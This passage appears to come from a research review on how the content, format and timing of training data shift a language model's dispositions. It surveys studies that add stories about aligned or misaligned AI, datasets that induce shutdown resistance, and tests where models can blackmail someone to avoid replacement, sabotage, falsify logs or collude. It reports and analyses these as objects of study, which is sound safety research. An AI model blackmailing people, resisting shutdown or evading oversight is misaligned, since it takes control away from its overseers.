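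The format had a larger effect. In one model, the trained belief gained 22 points when the reactions were the model's own replies in a conversation, 16.5 when they were the thoughts of someone called Sam, and 11.2 when they were examples on a worksheet. The model learned to predict the sentences about equally well in each case. Grammatical person doesn't explain the difference, since a first-person diary had less effect than the reports of Sam's thoughts. This agrees with Brazilek and Dunn, who found that writing in the first person made no difference. It seems to matter more that the text appears where the model's own replies will later go, which is a form of relevance.

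"Belief" may be too strong a word here. When the researchers corrected for how probable each reply was under a neutral prompt, the gain in one model fell from 22 points to 6.1 and was no longer specific to the trained belief. The model had mostly come to favour certain kinds of remark in any situation, which could reflect a disposition or just a habit of speech. The "I don't know" result is better evidence of a disposition, because the training data contained no factual questions.

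About a third of the reactions contained emotion words, and the study didn't compare dramatic events with dull ones. But it does show that a few hundred remarks about ordinary life are enough to shift a tendency.

### Side effects of ordinary-looking data

Wu's reactions have an obvious theme, and someone who read a few dozen would probably guess the belief behind them. In other datasets, even an expert may not see a theme.

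*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for datasets that resemble normal assistant training but make a model more likely to show one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, threatening the user or acting distressed. The search found 6,575 of these datasets, each with about 150 questions and answers. One consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

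"Surprising" here refers to the effect of text that looks ordinary, whereas for Sun and colleagues it referred to text to which the model assigned a low probability.

Ye and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to read some of the datasets and choose which of the eight behaviours each would cause. The participants were right 63% of the time. Guessing would have scored 50%, because most of the datasets cause more than one of the behaviours. A leading language model scored 86%, though it benefited from often answering "resisting shutdown", which two thirds of the test datasets caused. When only the behaviour that the search had aimed for counted as correct, the people scored 21% and the model 57%, against 12.5% for guessing.

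These effects extended beyond the small model used in the search, and 72% of the datasets also worked on all five of the other models tested. But many were modest, and some disappeared when the team repeated the training. The search shows that text can change a disposition without looking remarkable, but it can't show how often normal training data has hidden effects of this kind, because it kept only datasets that worked.

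### Does what strikes a reader move a model?

Text that readers find surprising, vivid or assertive only sometimes has a stronger effect on a model, so a reader's reaction is not a reliable guide. Research on people has found that becoming absorbed in a concrete story changes attitudes more than direct argument does. In the animal-welfare study, however, story form helped but concrete detail did harm, and plain moral language had the more consistent effect. Memorable metaphors did not have a stronger effect either. Few people would remember a comparison of hope to a compass, yet one example was enough to reinforce it. "Ice cream eaten alone after a breakup" is hard to forget, but the model never produced another like it after one example.

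*Believe It or Not* attributed the same false claims to famous institutions, to invented ones or to nobody. The attribution made no difference to how firmly the model adopted the claims, although human readers care who is speaking.

A reader's judgement still has some value, however. In the study by Ye and colleagues, 84% of the datasets whose effects the automated auditors predicted correctly worked on all five other models, compared with 53% of those whose effects no auditor predicted correctly. Effects that make sense to a careful reader seem to be more robust, even if such a reader misses many others.

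None of these experiments compared vivid and plain accounts of the same AI misbehaviour. If the animal-welfare results carry over, a dry essay arguing that an AI is right to resist being shut down could do more harm than a thriller full of sensory detail.

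## Documents seen late in training

Later text has less chance to overwrite what a model learns from a document seen late in training, but the document also changes the model less because the learning rate is falling. The training schedule determines which effect is stronger, and for the most common training method researchers can partly predict the balance.

### The final parameters as a moving average

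Most developers train language models with AdamW, which moves the parameters at each step in a direction based on recent gradients. It also shrinks the parameters slightly towards zero. This shrinking, known as weight decay, gradually reduces the effect of earlier moves.

Let ηₜ be the learning rate at step t, λ the strength of weight decay, and uₜ the direction of the move. The parameters θ then change as follows:

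θₜ = (1 − ηₜλ) θₜ₋₁ − ηₜuₜ

Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, build on an observation by Wang and Aitchison that this is a moving average. If αₜ stands for ηₜλ and xₜ for −uₜ/λ, the same equation reads

θₜ = (1 − αₜ) θₜ₋₁ + αₜxₜ

Each step keeps a fraction 1 − α of the old parameters and mixes in a fraction α of something new. After T steps, the weight of step i in the final parameters is

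cᵢ = αᵢ · (1 − αᵢ₊₁)(1 − αᵢ₊₂) … (1 − α_T)

The first factor is the size of the original update, and the others give the fraction of it that remains after later training steps.

Suppose training lasts 10,000 steps and α falls in a straight line from 0.001 to zero. If every step counted equally, each would have a weight of 100 millionths. The table compares the actual weights with those under a constant learning rate.

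| Point in training | α at that point | Fraction left at the end | Final weight (millionths) | Final weight if α stays at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0009 | 1.7% | 16 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.0005 | 29% | 143 | 7 |
| 68% | 0.00032 | 60% | 192 | 41 |
| 90% | 0.0001 | 95% | 95 | 368 |
| 99% | 0.00001 | almost 100% | 10 | 905 |

When the learning rate falls during training, a document seen midway through counts about nine times as much as an early one and fourteen times as much as one seen 99% of the way through. When the learning rate is constant, the document at 99% counts more than 130 times as much as the one in the middle.

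The peak is at 68% when the starting α multiplied by the number of steps equals 10. A larger product moves the peak later, and a smaller one moves it earlier. With almost no weight decay, early updates barely shrink, so each document's weight follows the learning rate and documents from early in the run count most.

### Testing a finished model on its own training data

An update's large weight in the parameters doesn't guarantee a large effect on behaviour. An early update was suited to the model as it was then, and may no longer help the model predict the document after the other parameters have changed. Bergsma and colleagues call this minimizer drift.

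To measure what a model retains, they take the finished model and compute its loss on each batch of training data, in the order in which it saw them. The result is a training re-evaluation curve. All the batches come from the same mixture of text, so a dip in the curve shows a period from which the model retained more. They predict the shape of the curve, on a scale where 1 means nothing retained, with

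predicted loss = 1 − c(t)^p · t^m

Here t is the fraction of training completed, c(t) is the rescaled weight from the moving average, and p and m are fitted to the data. The factor t^m discounts early documents to allow for drift. If p and m were both 1 in the example above, the middle document would count 46 times as much as the early one, up from nine, and the document at 99% would count more than the early one instead of less.

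Bergsma and colleagues studied about 600 of these curves, for models with 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters. When the learning rate fell steadily to zero, the lowest point came slightly before the end of training. When the rate dropped to a hundredth of its maximum after 70% of the steps, the lowest point came before the drop.

They then tested whether the curve shows where to put useful text. They trained models with 610 million parameters on 50 billion tokens, 5 billion of them from a mixture rich in computer code. For each of three learning-rate schedules, they trained ten models, each with the code-rich text in a different tenth of training. For all three schedules, the best position was where the curve was lowest. They tested the models on new code-rich text, so the result shows that timing affected what the models learned in general as well as what they remembered.

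They also say the method can explain why training Llama 3 405B on a mathematics benchmark's own training questions at the end of pretraining did not improve its score on that benchmark. Saving the best text for the very end may therefore waste some of it.

The dips became shallower as the amount of training text per parameter increased. If this continues at larger scales, position should matter less for models trained on very large amounts of text.

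### Early passages that a model forgot

*Hubble* includes six models that saw the inserted passages during only part of training. Two saw them in the first or second half, and four saw them in a single quarter. Each model had 1 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens.

The model that saw the passages only in the first quarter of training had not memorized them by the end. The model that saw them only in the last quarter memorized more than a model that saw them throughout.

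Putting all the passages in one quarter of training also made them four times as dense as spreading them throughout. The higher density can't explain the difference between the first and last quarters, because it was the same in both, but it may explain part of the last quarter's advantage over spreading the passages throughout.

### Forgetting that the finished model hides

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues tracked individual documents through a repeat of the official 50-billion-token midtraining of OLMo 2 1B, which had already pretrained on 4 trillion tokens. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, then randomly chose one document from each pair to insert. The Allen Institute for AI had released a run with the same data in the same order, so the researchers could compare their model with one that had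 not trained on the inserted documents.

One exposure raised a new document's log-probability by an average of 0.0221 per token relative to its partner, making each token about 2% more probable. The effect at the end of training hardly depended on when the model had seen the document, but saved copies of the model show that the effect changed a lot between the exposure and the end.

| Document inserted | Effect soon afterwards | Fraction left at the end | Effect at the end |
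|---|---|---|---|
| Before update 4,000 | 0.0843 | 21% | 0.018 |
| After update 20,000 | 0.0217 | 82% | 0.018 |

(The last column is the product of the two before it.)

Early documents initially had about four times as much effect as late ones because the learning rate was higher, but the model then forgot most of it. It had little time to forget the late documents. These two differences almost exactly cancelled out, so someone who tested only the finished model could easily conclude that it had forgotten nothing. The true peaks were probably higher than measured, because the first measurement came on average about 500 updates after each document.

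Weight decay can explain only a small part of the forgetting. The run had 23,852 updates, a weight decay of 0.1 and a starting learning rate of about 0.0000745. Their product is only 0.18, compared with 10 in the worked example, and weight decay would have left more than 90% of even the first update in place. Most of the forgetting must have come from other text changing the model, as in minimizer drift.

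Banaei and colleagues warn that the cancellation depends on the learning-rate schedule. *Hubble* found no such cancellation, perhaps because its models were training from scratch and their parameters were still changing a great deal. *Hubble*'s models had seen 100 tokens per parameter by the end of training, whereas OLMo 2 had seen about 4,000 by the start of midtraining. Re-evaluation curves also flatten with more text per parameter, which supports this explanation. The amount of later text probably isn't the main reason, since at least 75 billion tokens followed the first quarter of *Hubble*'s training and at least 41 billion followed the early documents in OLMo 2.

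The tests also differ in sensitivity. A 2% change per token is detectable across thousands of pairs, but it would make almost no difference when a model fills in a missing detail from a biography.

On this measure, the effect of a repeated document grew roughly in proportion to the number of copies. The average effect rose from 0.0232 for one copy of an arXiv paper to 0.7258 for 32. Four copies had about the same effect whether they were packed into 1% of the run (0.0757) or spread out (0.0802).

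The result most relevant to dispositions may be the one for arXiv papers that neither model had trained on. The new model assigned these papers a log-probability 0.0421 per token higher than the original model did. Most of the inserted text came from arXiv, and training on other papers apparently raised a paper's log-probability more than training on the paper itself, which added 0.0232. A disposition resembles this spillover more than memory of one document. But the researchers spread the insertions over almost the whole run, so their results can't show whether papers inserted later in training have more spillover.

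After the full official post-training, 89% of the average effect remained. However, the effects on individual pairs before and after post-training correlated at only 0.32, so the documents with the largest effects were often different.

### The same examples in two orders

Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A Helps B While B Hurts A*, tested the effect of order more directly by fine-tuning models on identical examples in opposite orders. They generated several types of questions and answers from neuroscience papers, trained the models on two types in separate blocks, and tested them on a third.

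In the clearest case, the blocks were definitions and critiques of research methods, and the test questions required combining two pieces of evidence. A model with 4 billion parameters scored 9.55 percentage points higher when the definitions came last. Models with 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters showed similar gaps. Keeping the learning rate constant widened the gap in the 4-billion-parameter model to 15.12 points, which makes sense because a falling learning rate weakens the effect of the last block.

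Both models in each comparison saw the same text the same number of times, so the text's share of the data, the number of exposures and its vividness can't explain the gap. But the results don't support a rule that the last text has the most influence. Siboni and Rostami predicted that accuracy would be higher when the more helpful type of example came last, but this held for only one of five pairs of types. Three results were unclear, and for the fifth pair, putting the more helpful type last lowered accuracy by 5.5 points.

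Splitting the data into two solid blocks is also the most extreme way to order it. Developers normally shuffle pretraining text, which should make order effects much smaller, except where they change the mixture between stages.

### When early text gets in the way

Early text may also affect how well a model can learn from later text. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, use the term "primacy bias" for cases where early training makes later learning worse. They first trained small image-recognition networks on images with random labels, then mostly on correctly labelled ones. Narrow networks ended up less accurate than same-sized networks that had started with correct labels, while wide networks ended up about as accurate either way.

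In one experiment, language models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters spent the first half of training on code, mathematics, German or Finnish, and the second half mostly on English. At all three sizes, these models predicted English less well than models that had started with English.

The language result is harder to interpret. The models that started with English were also trained on about twice as much of it, so the amount of English could explain part of the gap, although Harwani and Zheng say that each half was largely long enough for learning to level off. They also gave the larger models more training data, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of size.

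The image experiments suggest that larger models learn more easily from late training data, but the language experiments don't yet show this. If it is true of language models, experiments on small models could underestimate how a few late documents would affect a large one.

### Late documents about AI

The evidence so far concerns memory, skills and the prediction of ordinary text. Tice and colleagues tested whether timing matters for a disposition. They included synthetic documents about AI throughout training for some models and only near the end for others.

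| When the model saw the documents | Synthetic tokens | Share of the text at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout pretraining and midtraining | 5.5 billion | about 1% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | about 1% |
| A final extra stage only | 0.5 billion | 50% |

Before post-training, documents about well-behaved AIs made the models choose misaligned actions less often, and documents about misaligned AIs made them do so more often. Both effects were larger when the documents were introduced later. Introducing 500 million tokens late had at least as large an effect as spreading about ten times as many throughout training.

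Recency can't explain all of this. The models trained on the documents throughout also got 500 million tokens of them during midtraining, the same as the midtraining-only models. The earlier 5 billion tokens should have added to the effect, or at worst made no difference. One possible explanation is that the documents would have produced larger gradients in the midtraining-only models because those models hadn't been trained on anything like them before. Another is chance, since the researchers trained each version only once.

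In the final extra stage, the documents' large share of the text could also explain the effect.

Post-training removed most of the difference. Models trained on documents about well-behaved AIs then chose misaligned actions 13.2% of the time if they had seen the documents throughout, and 15.2% if only in the final stage. With one run of each, a two-point gap means little. But the number of tokens differed elevenfold, so such a small gap is evidence that exposure count alone doesn't determine the result.

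The late documents may have lost their lead partly because post-training added billions of tokens after them, so they were no longer the most recent text the model had seen. Late documents can still have lasting effects, though. Tice and colleagues report that some of their later insertions of documents about misaligned AI led to more misaligned choices even after post-training.

### A record of when the model learned something

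Late text could also matter if a model could tell which of its knowledge was recent. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on six sets of facts about famous people, one set after another. They replaced the names with random strings so the model couldn't use what it already knew about these people.

The researchers then recorded the model's activations as it read new questions about each person, and averaged the activations for each set. The six averages lined up along one direction in the order the model had trained on the sets. A simple classifier could use the activations to tell people in the first set from people in the last about 90% of the time, including people left out of the classifier's training. Differences in the model's loss or confidence did not seem to explain the result.

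When the researchers trained the model on one of the older sets again, that set moved to the recent end. Training on one set for 15 passes instead of five also moved it in that direction, so the signal reflects how much the model trained on a set as well as when. After another 30 passes through all six sets mixed together, the classifier was still right about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

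These experiments show that models contain information about when they saw training data, but not that they normally use it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues needed extra fine-tuning to get the model to report which stage a name came from, with about 80% accuracy. If models did use the signal on their own, they might treat a batch of late documents about AI as separate from their general knowledge. That is speculation, and pretraining on shuffled text may leave a much weaker signal.

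### Recency and the other changes in midtraining

Developers rarely change only the timing of documents. In Tice's experiments, midtraining also raised the learning rate again, let the model read passages eight times as long, and added higher-quality text and multiple-choice questions. Because the misalignment test was also multiple-choice, practice with the format could have made the models' tendencies easier to measure, although it can't explain differences between versions that all had the same practice.

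*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* compares several kinds of midtraining data by testing models after fine-tuning on a particular task. In a model with 1 billion parameters, adding code lowered the loss on Python from 2.174 to 1.888, while adding mathematics did not change it. On mathematics problems, adding mathematics lowered the loss from 0.942 to 0.851, while adding code lowered it only to 0.927. Higher-quality web text did not help with either task.

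These results suggest that the relevance of documents matters more than their quality or simply being seen late in training. However, the researchers introduced the web text much later than the code or mathematics, so timing could partly explain why it did not help.

The paper also found that the best share of code in the mixture depended on when it was introduced. Code could make up a large share if it came in early, but a smaller share worked better if it came in late, and a larger share did not make up for the delay. In two smaller models, a mixture with 20% code from early in training worked better than switching entirely to code for roughly the last third, even though the late switch used about twice as many tokens of code.

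This is hard to reconcile with the idea that later text always counts for more. Tice's late documents seemed to have the strongest effect when measured before post-training, whereas these models were tested only after fine-tuning. Bergsma's experiment, which put the same text in ten different positions, would isolate timing better. Repeating it with stories about AI, and measuring misaligned choices before and after post-training, would show whether the best position for changing a base model is also the best for changing the assistant.

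## Adding stories about AI to the training data

Experiments on code, metaphors and gibberish give only indirect evidence about the effect of stories in which an AI deceives people or behaves well. Three teams have added such stories to a model's training and measured what the model did afterwards. Their results range from a large effect to almost none.

### The self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis

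The self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis, the worry described at the start, is that a model learns from its training text that AI systems scheme, and does the same once a prompt or post-training identifies it as an AI. Tice and colleagues take the name from a March 2025 essay by the DeepMind researcher Alexander Turner. They propose that this happens through out-of-context learning, as in the Pangolin example.

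The word "self-fulfilling" fits because so much of the text consists of warnings. *AI 2027*, a popular scenario about where AI might lead, describes Agent-4, a system that needs to make its successor loyal to itself without alarming the people who are worried about it. People read this as a warning, but a model trained on it gets another example of an AI that schemes.

The hypothesis could be false even if models misbehave, because many human characters lie to save themselves, and a model might learn the habit from them. Retraining a model without the text about AI helps distinguish these possibilities.

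### Four versions of one model

Tice and colleagues did this in January 2026 and also tried adding text. They trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model on about 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining.

One version used ordinary data. For another, the researchers removed every document that matched a blocklist, which covered general discussion of AI as well as negative portrayals of intelligent non-human characters such as HAL. The blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data, which the researchers replaced with repeats of other documents. The remaining two versions used the ordinary data plus 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents, about 1% of the total. These documents showed an AI behaving badly in one version and behaving well in the other.

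Six language models wrote nearly 15 million of these documents as research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, science fiction and film summaries. Each document describes an AI in a situation like one of the test questions, says which of two actions it takes, and explains why it avoided the other, so even the aligned stories discuss deception and power-seeking. A keyword search for those subjects would find many matches in both sets, although the two sets had very different effects.

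Blog posts, podcasts and similar material supplied 2,671 of the test questions, and each synthetic document matches one of these questions. A textbook on AI safety supplied the other 1,503, for which the researchers wrote no documents. The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned action before post-training.

| Training data | Matched questions | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
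| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned stories added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned stories added | 9% | 6% |

Removing the text about AI lowered the rate of misaligned choices by 14 points on the matched questions and 18 on the held-out ones. Existing writing about AI therefore seems to have made the ordinary model more misaligned, which is the hypothesis's central claim. But the filtered model still chose the misaligned action on nearly a third of the matched questions. Some of those choices could be due to writing about AI that the blocklist missed, text about human characters, or confusion.

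### Equal shares with unequal effects

The aligned and misaligned stories made up the same share of the data, but the aligned ones lowered the rate by 36 points, while the misaligned ones raised it by only 6. A theory based on share explains this difference poorly.

Suppose the rate of misaligned choices always equals the share of misbehaviour in text about AI. Suppose also that the existing text about AI is the 9.3% of pretraining data that the blocklist flagged, and that the new stories add one more percent. At a baseline of 45%, about 4.2 of the 9.3 parts would show misbehaviour. Adding one part of misaligned stories would make that 5.2 parts out of 10.3, or 50%, while adding one part of aligned stories would make it 4.2 out of 10.3, or 41%. The real figures were 51% and 9%, so the theory is almost exactly right about the misaligned stories but predicts far too high a rate for the aligned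 ones.

Perhaps most of the flagged text is irrelevant to the questions, so the new stories had less to compete with. If only 0.25 parts were relevant, the aligned stories would lower the rate to 9%, as observed, but the misaligned stories would raise it to 89%, which was not observed. No single amount of relevant text fits both results.

One possible explanation is that the web already has so many stories about misaligned AI that adding more might have little effect, while examples of good behaviour in dangerous situations are rarer, so each new one might have more. Another possibility is that the aligned stories were consistent with the rest of the training text. The filtered model preferred the aligned action despite being trained on little text about AI, so ordinary writing seems to favour that action already. Fortier and colleagues found something similar with metaphors, where one example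 was enough to strengthen a comparison that the model already favoured.

The 6-point figure may also be a fluke. Tice and colleagues tested the models repeatedly during midtraining, and the misaligned-story model's rate fell substantially in the first 2,000 steps, although the share of misaligned stories hadn't changed. They found no obvious mistake in their set-up that would explain the drop. When they added misaligned stories only at the end of training, the rate rose by 29 points, not 6, to 73%. Aligned stories added at the same point still had the larger effect, lowering the rate to 1%, but the two effects were much closer in size.

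The effects of removing and adding text are also hard to compare. Adding 1% had more than twice the effect of removing 9.3%, but this is weak evidence against the importance of frequency because the blocklist removed good and bad portrayals together, along with a great deal of text that merely mentions AI. A better comparison comes from another model, which had the aligned stories but none of the flagged text. It chose the misaligned action 4% of the time on the matched questions, against 9% for the model that had both. With the stories included, the flagged text made a difference of only five points despite being much larger in volume, so the stories had a far greater effect per token.

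### Salience or relevance?

A small set of stories outweighed a large amount of other text, but this isn't clear evidence of a salience effect, because the stories weren't a random sample of writing about AI. Each matched question had about 2,800 documents written for it in each direction. That is roughly two million tokens on a single dilemma, about the length of sixteen novels, and hardly anything on the web could be as relevant to the test.

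The aligned-story model's rate on the held-out questions fell from 40% to 6%, which shows that it had learned more than the answers to particular questions. The misaligned stories had no effect on the held-out questions. However, the held-out questions closely resemble the others. The same language model wrote both sets in the same format, and both cover familiar worries from AI safety research, so a document about one question could easily help with another.

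The effects were smaller on tests less closely related to the documents. On a standard set of personality questions, the aligned stories lowered the model's scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy, but they hardly changed broad traits such as agreeableness. The researchers concluded that the documents may have a fairly narrow effect on personality. They also found that the aligned stories don't protect a model against emergent misalignment.

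Another comparison by Tice and colleagues bears on vividness. For models trained without the flagged text, they tried adding two kinds of long fiction to midtraining in place of the short documents matched to the questions. One was 5,219 rewritten classics, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and loyal AI companion. The other was 28,872 stories about a virtuous character whose name was a newly invented token. Both did much worse than the matched documents, even though the rewritten classics came to 880 million tokens and the matched documents to about 500 million.

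The novels did not work better than the summaries, although a novel with characters and a plot is surely more vivid to a reader than a summary of what an AI did about a faulty audit. This suggests that vividness is not the main factor, but the novels also had less relevant content. Most of their text is about scenery and other people, the AI is often a minor character, and the situations are seldom dangerous. The comparison therefore shows that story form can't make up for a lack of relevant content, but it doesn't show what story form would add if the content were the same.

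The invented character did help in one case, when the prompt told the model that it was this character. The model then chose misaligned actions less often than the ordinary model did. This suggests that stories can build up expectations about a named character as well as about AI in general.

### How far to trust the percentages

Every figure above comes from a two-option test of a single training run, and the reported margins of error cover only differences between prompt formats. A gap of 36 points is very unlikely to be due to chance, but a gap of 6 points could be.

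The ordinary model, which serves as the baseline, also favoured one answer position more than the other versions did. Because the test presents the options in both orders, this bias pulls its score towards 50%. Part of the fall from 45% could therefore come from the other versions responding more to what the options say, not from a change in what they prefer. The bias can't explain the rates above 70% when misaligned stories were added late, which are well above what guessing would produce.

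### What survived post-training

The four versions then went through the same post-training. It began with 2.15 million example conversations, about 150,000 of them on safety, and continued with 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives the rates on the matched questions.

| Training data | Before post-training | After | After, when told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
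| Ordinary | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Misaligned stories added | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Aligned stories added | 9% | 13% | 9% |

The model trained on aligned stories kept most of its advantage after billions of tokens of post-training, though its misalignment rate rose from 9% to 13%. Tice and colleagues attribute the rise to the safety examples used in post-training, which mostly teach a model to refuse harmful requests from users, whereas the test questions are about an AI that seeks power or deceives its developers.

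The model trained on misaligned stories was the most misaligned of the four before post-training, but afterwards it was less misaligned than both the ordinary model and the filtered one. The same reversal appears on the held-out questions, where its misalignment rate was 19% and the ordinary model's was 29%. This may be because a model that sees many early examples of bad behaviour represents it more distinctly, which makes it easier for post-training to suppress. The researchers cite *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) for this explanation.

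That may be right, but only if the misaligned stories help when they come early in training and harm when they come late. Models that saw them only in midtraining or at the very end stayed at about 45% after post-training, well above the ordinary model. The early-story model had already behaved strangely during midtraining, so its result seems at least as likely to be an accident of that one run. Repeating the run would show which explanation is correct.

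Post-trained models also allow a more direct test of the hypothesis, because a developer can tell them that they are AIs. When the prompt added that the model was an AI assistant, the ordinary model's rate rose from 35% to 41%, and from 29% to 39% on the held-out questions. The filtered model's rate barely changed. The hypothesis predicts this difference, since telling a model that it is an AI should matter only if its training data included text about AI. However, the rate didn't change for the model trained on extra misaligned stories either, even though its training data contained the most text about bad AI. Llama 2, an older public model of similar size, improved from 44% to 30%.

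The stories may not be necessary. Two more recent public models, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, each with 7 billion parameters, chose misaligned actions 17% and 15% of the time without any special documents, close to the 13% for the model trained on aligned stories. They trained on many times more text than the experimental models. Perhaps a better model picks the aligned option simply because it understands the question.

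Lost ability does not explain the aligned-story model's low misalignment rate of 13%. The model's average score on seven tests of general ability did fall from 49% to 45%, and its score on one two-option test of physical common sense fell from 66% to 55%. But getting worse at two-option questions would move its misalignment rate towards 50%.

### A larger model and harder tests

In March 2026 OpenAI tried the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its reasoning models. It trained one copy on 230,000 aligned documents, about 340 million tokens, another on the same number of misaligned documents, and a third on neither. All three then had the same post-training for reasoning in mathematics, coding and question answering. The team left out safety training because it could have hidden or exaggerated the effect of the documents. The three resulting models were equally capable.

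On the original study's questions, the aligned-document copy did best and the misaligned-document copy did worst, as expected. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and all three copies chose the aligned option more often than the smaller models had. The gap was even smaller on the textbook questions.

Seven chat tests gave much more mixed results. They ranged from real ChatGPT conversations that tend to bring out deception to a scenario in which a model can blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. The two copies with extra documents scored about the same on five of the seven. The aligned-document copy did better on the blackmail test, and the copy trained on documents about misaligned AI behaved better on a set of hard trade-offs in fields such as health and law.

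In agentic tests, which included chances to falsify logs and secretly break rules, all three copies had statistically indistinguishable average scores. The aligned-document copy did best at avoiding collusion with other AI agents and worst at verifying a long document.

Relevance predicts this pattern. If the share of stories in the training data set a general disposition, the effect should also have appeared in the chat and agentic tests. However, the two studies differed in more than how closely their tests resembled the documents. OpenAI used 340 million synthetic tokens, about a sixteenth as many as the main runs of the original study, and says that may be too few. Its model also went through reinforcement learning, which the smaller models did not. On the chat and agentic tests, further reinforcement learning changed the scores more than the documents did.

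### Does any writing about alignment help?

One of OpenAI's results fits poorly with the self-fulfilling hypothesis. The copy trained on misaligned documents did at least as well on every chat test as the copy trained on neither kind, and substantially better on the blackmail and hard trade-off tests. A model that simply imitated the AI systems in its training text should have done worse.

OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document make alignment more salient to the model. A model trained on many documents about how an AI can go wrong might then need fewer examples to learn good behaviour during reinforcement learning. In this sense of salience, a document's effect comes from its topic, regardless of whether the AI in it behaves well or how dramatic the story is.

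The suggestion fits the strange recovery of the misaligned-story model after post-training, but not the rest of the original study. The filtered model was trained on less text about AI than any other version, yet it ended up better than the ordinary one. The models trained on misaligned stories late in the process ended up worse, even though their training on the subject was recent. It is also unclear what good behaviour OpenAI's models could have learned quickly from mathematics and coding problems, although their scores on every chat test except blackmail rose during reinforcement learning.

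Two more mundane explanations are possible. The third copy had no extra training, so 340 million tokens of synthetic text on any subject might have produced the same improvement. Alternatively, the documents may have taught the models to recognise when someone is testing them. OpenAI raises this possibility and recommends controlling for it.

Training two more copies of the model would resolve much of this uncertainty. One would train on the same amount of synthetic text about something unrelated, such as shipping law. The other would train on documents that discuss AI misbehaviour at length but never show what an AI chose to do. If the effect comes from the topic, the second copy should match the copies trained on aligned and misaligned stories, and all three should outperform the copy trained on shipping law. Saving and testing each model at several points during reinforcement learning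 would show whether the topic speeds up learning or only gives the model a head start. To check whether the models recognise tests, researchers could count how often their written reasoning mentions an evaluation, and include some tests taken from ordinary use.

### Stories that had nothing to do with the test

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic got better results from stories. Their main measure was the average rate of misbehaviour in three fictional dilemmas, in which a model can blackmail someone, sabotage a competitor's research or frame a person for a crime. They prompted a base model to write fiction about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. The stories were not about the three dilemmas.

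Training on 14 million tokens of these stories, followed by ordinary chat transcripts, significantly reduced misbehaviour compared with training on the chat transcripts alone. That is far less text than the 5.5 billion tokens in the first study. A larger mixture of stories and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

Models trained on more constitution documents had lower blackmail rates, and the rate kept falling as the total rose to about 350 million tokens. The smaller sets weren't exact samples of the larger ones, but the researchers doubt that this made much difference. If a few memorable stories had caused all of the improvement, it should have levelled off much sooner. The experiment can't separate the effect of the amount of this text from the effect of its share of the training data, because both rose together.

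The stories don't seem to have needed drama to work either. Kutasov and colleagues wrote about 12,000 in which an AI shows what they call good mental health, for example by setting boundaries or handling criticism calmly. Many describe only an awkward conversation with a user. Adding the stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The stories do narrate the AI's thoughts and feelings, which is one form of vividness. The researchers say that they don't know which feature of the stories matters, and that any stories about a kind and ethical AI might work.

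What the study lacks is a set of stories about a badly behaved AI, or about no AI at all. In OpenAI's experiment, both aligned and misaligned documents reduced blackmail, and the aligned ones reduced it more. Some of Anthropic's improvement could therefore come from the subject matter alone. I think it is unlikely that all of it does, given how

 large the fall was.

### The same good behaviour, with and without reasons

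The Anthropic team also fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on chat transcripts. This was an unusually good test of frequency and relevance, even though the transcripts are not pretraining documents.

| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies in which it also reasons about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
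| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

In both of the 30-million-token sets, the AI resists temptation every time, but the explanations differ. One set cut misbehaviour by 7 points and the other by 19. This agrees with Brazilek and Dunn's finding that moral language shifted a model's preferences more than a bare description did.

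Resemblance to the test is a poor predictor of results here too. The advice transcripts are quite unlike the test dilemmas, because the user is the one tempted and the AI only comments. They still worked as well as the best near-copies of the dilemmas, with a twenty-eighth of the text. The quality of the answers was crucial, however. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the advice data left misbehaviour at 19%.

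Kutasov and colleagues then ran a broader automated audit of the models' behaviour. Training on near-copies of the test did not improve the audit results, while the model trained on advice did best overall. Training can therefore lower a model's score on a test while changing little else about its behaviour.

### When later training wins

Anthropic's improvements lasted through reinforcement learning, whereas the effects of OpenAI's documents tended to disappear. Anthropic's reinforcement learning used tasks that train a model to be harmless, which pushed in the same direction as the stories, while OpenAI's used mathematics, coding and reasoning questions.

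Baines and colleagues found that the post-training method can matter even when the task stays the same. Their models again acted as ship dispatchers who had to choose between following a charter and pursuing profit. When the models learned from worked examples consistent with both, those that had read about the charter followed it 34 percentage points more often than a control. When they learned by reinforcement without written reasoning, the advantage was only 8 points. When reinforcement learning included written reasoning, some models quoted the charter word for word but still chose the cheapest crew.

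In the main experiment, the 2% of examples that contradicted the charter were enough to override it, although there were only 164 of them against 190 million tokens of documents. The documents far outweighed them by count and by share of all the text, but the contrary examples were in the exact format of the test and came last, so both relevance and late exposure favoured them.

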